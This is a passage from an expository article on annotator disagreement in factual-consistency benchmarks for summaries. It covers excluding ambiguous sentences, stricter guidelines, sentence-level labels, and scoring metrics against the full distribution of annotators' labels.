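The simplest way to handle ambiguous sentences is to exclude them, since a metric shouldn't be penalized when its score fits one of two valid readings. When Koupaee and colleagues removed these sentences from their data, agreement between automatic evaluators and human labels rose in every setting they tested.

Leaving out ambiguous cases makes a benchmark easier than real use, because a deployed checker can't skip them. Finding these cases also takes a lot of human work, because models are not yet good at it. In Koupaee's best method, copies of a language model argue for opposite verdicts on a sentence, and a model then calls the sentence ambiguous if both sides have sound arguments. The method's balanced accuracy was only 71.4 percent.

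### Writing tighter guidelines

Some disagreements arise only because the instructions don't cover a case. In a pilot study for *FEQA* (2020), crowd workers could not agree on whether "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3" was faithful. The researchers then had annotators decide whether a sentence made sense before judging whether it was faithful.

Ding and colleagues use a similar decision tree and criticize looser schemes. FaithBench, an earlier benchmark, has a category for cases where the answer may depend on "whom you ask", which gives annotators little guidance. All of its annotators accepted a summary that mentions the 2014 Booker Prize, although the part of the source that Ding's team quotes identifies it only as the prize's 46th year. Ding's rule classifies this as Out-Dependent because a reader has to look up which year that was.

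Requiring concrete evidence seems especially useful for reducing disagreement. In *FECT* (2025), annotators checked claims about customer-service conversations. They agreed that a customer was satisfied with an insurance plan because the customer had replied "That's great news!" when asking about its coverage. Without such a message, they relied on their own assumptions and disagreed.

Annotators don't always follow detailed rules. Pagnoni and colleagues explained in their instructions how to treat pronouns that refer to the wrong thing, but when two annotators marked such an error and the third disagreed, the third chose "no error" about 70 percent of the time. A rule can also make annotators agree on a label that readers would dispute. For example, annotators can learn to reject every use of "Red Devils" for Manchester United, but football fans will still consider the statement supported.

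### Labeling smaller units

If annotators label each sentence, a program can apply the conjunctive rule for them. Judging one sentence is also easier than keeping a whole summary in mind. *LongEval* (2023) reports higher agreement for fine-grained labels than for ratings of whole summaries, with similar system rankings.

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. In *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), three annotators checked summaries of short stories sentence by sentence. Their kappa was 0.85, close to perfect. Yet they judged a summary about someone who "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day" to be consistent with a story whose narrator is luring a woman home to cut out her heart. They apparently read "Her heart was mine" as romantic.

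Subbiah and colleagues therefore tried two other methods. In one, three of the researchers labeled whole summaries and discussed their differences. In the other, three new annotators checked possible errors suggested by GPT-4. Both methods found errors that the sentence labels had missed, but missed some that those labels included. Of the errors that only two of the three original annotators had caught, the researchers found 52 percent and the new annotators found 76 percent. For one summary, all three of GPT-4's suggestions were wrong, but the annotators accepted one. The team recommends combining several methods, which multiplies the cost.

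Splitting a sentence into smaller units can also remove conditions that its main claim depends on. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the statement that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. The fragment "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops both conditions, so the source may no longer support it. *TriQua* keeps the main claim together with its conditions but scores each part. If only the year is wrong, the statement gets two thirds of the credit. This helps locate an error, but because the method averages the scores, anyone who wants a strict verdict has to apply the conjunctive rule afterwards.

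Smaller units also take more work. At TofuEval's average of 4.7 claims per sentence, a three-sentence summary requires 14 judgments instead of one.

### Keeping the disagreement

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues against reducing annotators' judgments to a single label. Plank uses "human label variation" to mean differences between plausible judgments, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. A majority vote discards this variation, and filtering out disputed examples wastes data. Plank asks researchers to publish every annotator's label and to compare a model's output with the full distribution of labels as well as with the majority label.

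One way to make that comparison is cross-entropy. If a share *h* of annotators accepts a statement and a metric gives it a probability *q* of being supported, the penalty is

−*h* log *q* − (1 − *h*) log(1 − *q*).

Suppose six of ten annotators accept the "Red Devils" statement. A metric that outputs 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.67, and one that outputs 0.99 gets 1.85. If the benchmark kept only the majority label, "supported", the penalties would be 0.51 and 0.01, so the overconfident metric would get the lower penalty.

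This approach needs many annotators per example. With ten, a 60 percent share still has a standard error of about 15 points. The distribution also depends on who the annotators are, and a group of football fans would produce a different one. In a comparison by Subbiah and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers passed 97 percent of the story summaries, Upwork freelancers 64 percent and the researchers 45 percent. Much of that spread must come from annotators missing errors, and a metric trained to reproduce it would miss them too. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from meaningful variation remains an open problem.

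Ding and colleagues offer a compromise that needs fewer annotators. They rank their categories from contradicted to explicitly supported, with Ambiguous and Out-Dependent in between, and count how often a checker puts two sentences in the wrong order. Ties count as half an error. A checker can then give the green jacket sentence a middling score without penalty, as long as it ranks invented facts lower and clear paraphrases higher. A checker that answers only yes or no has to group the sentence with one or the other.
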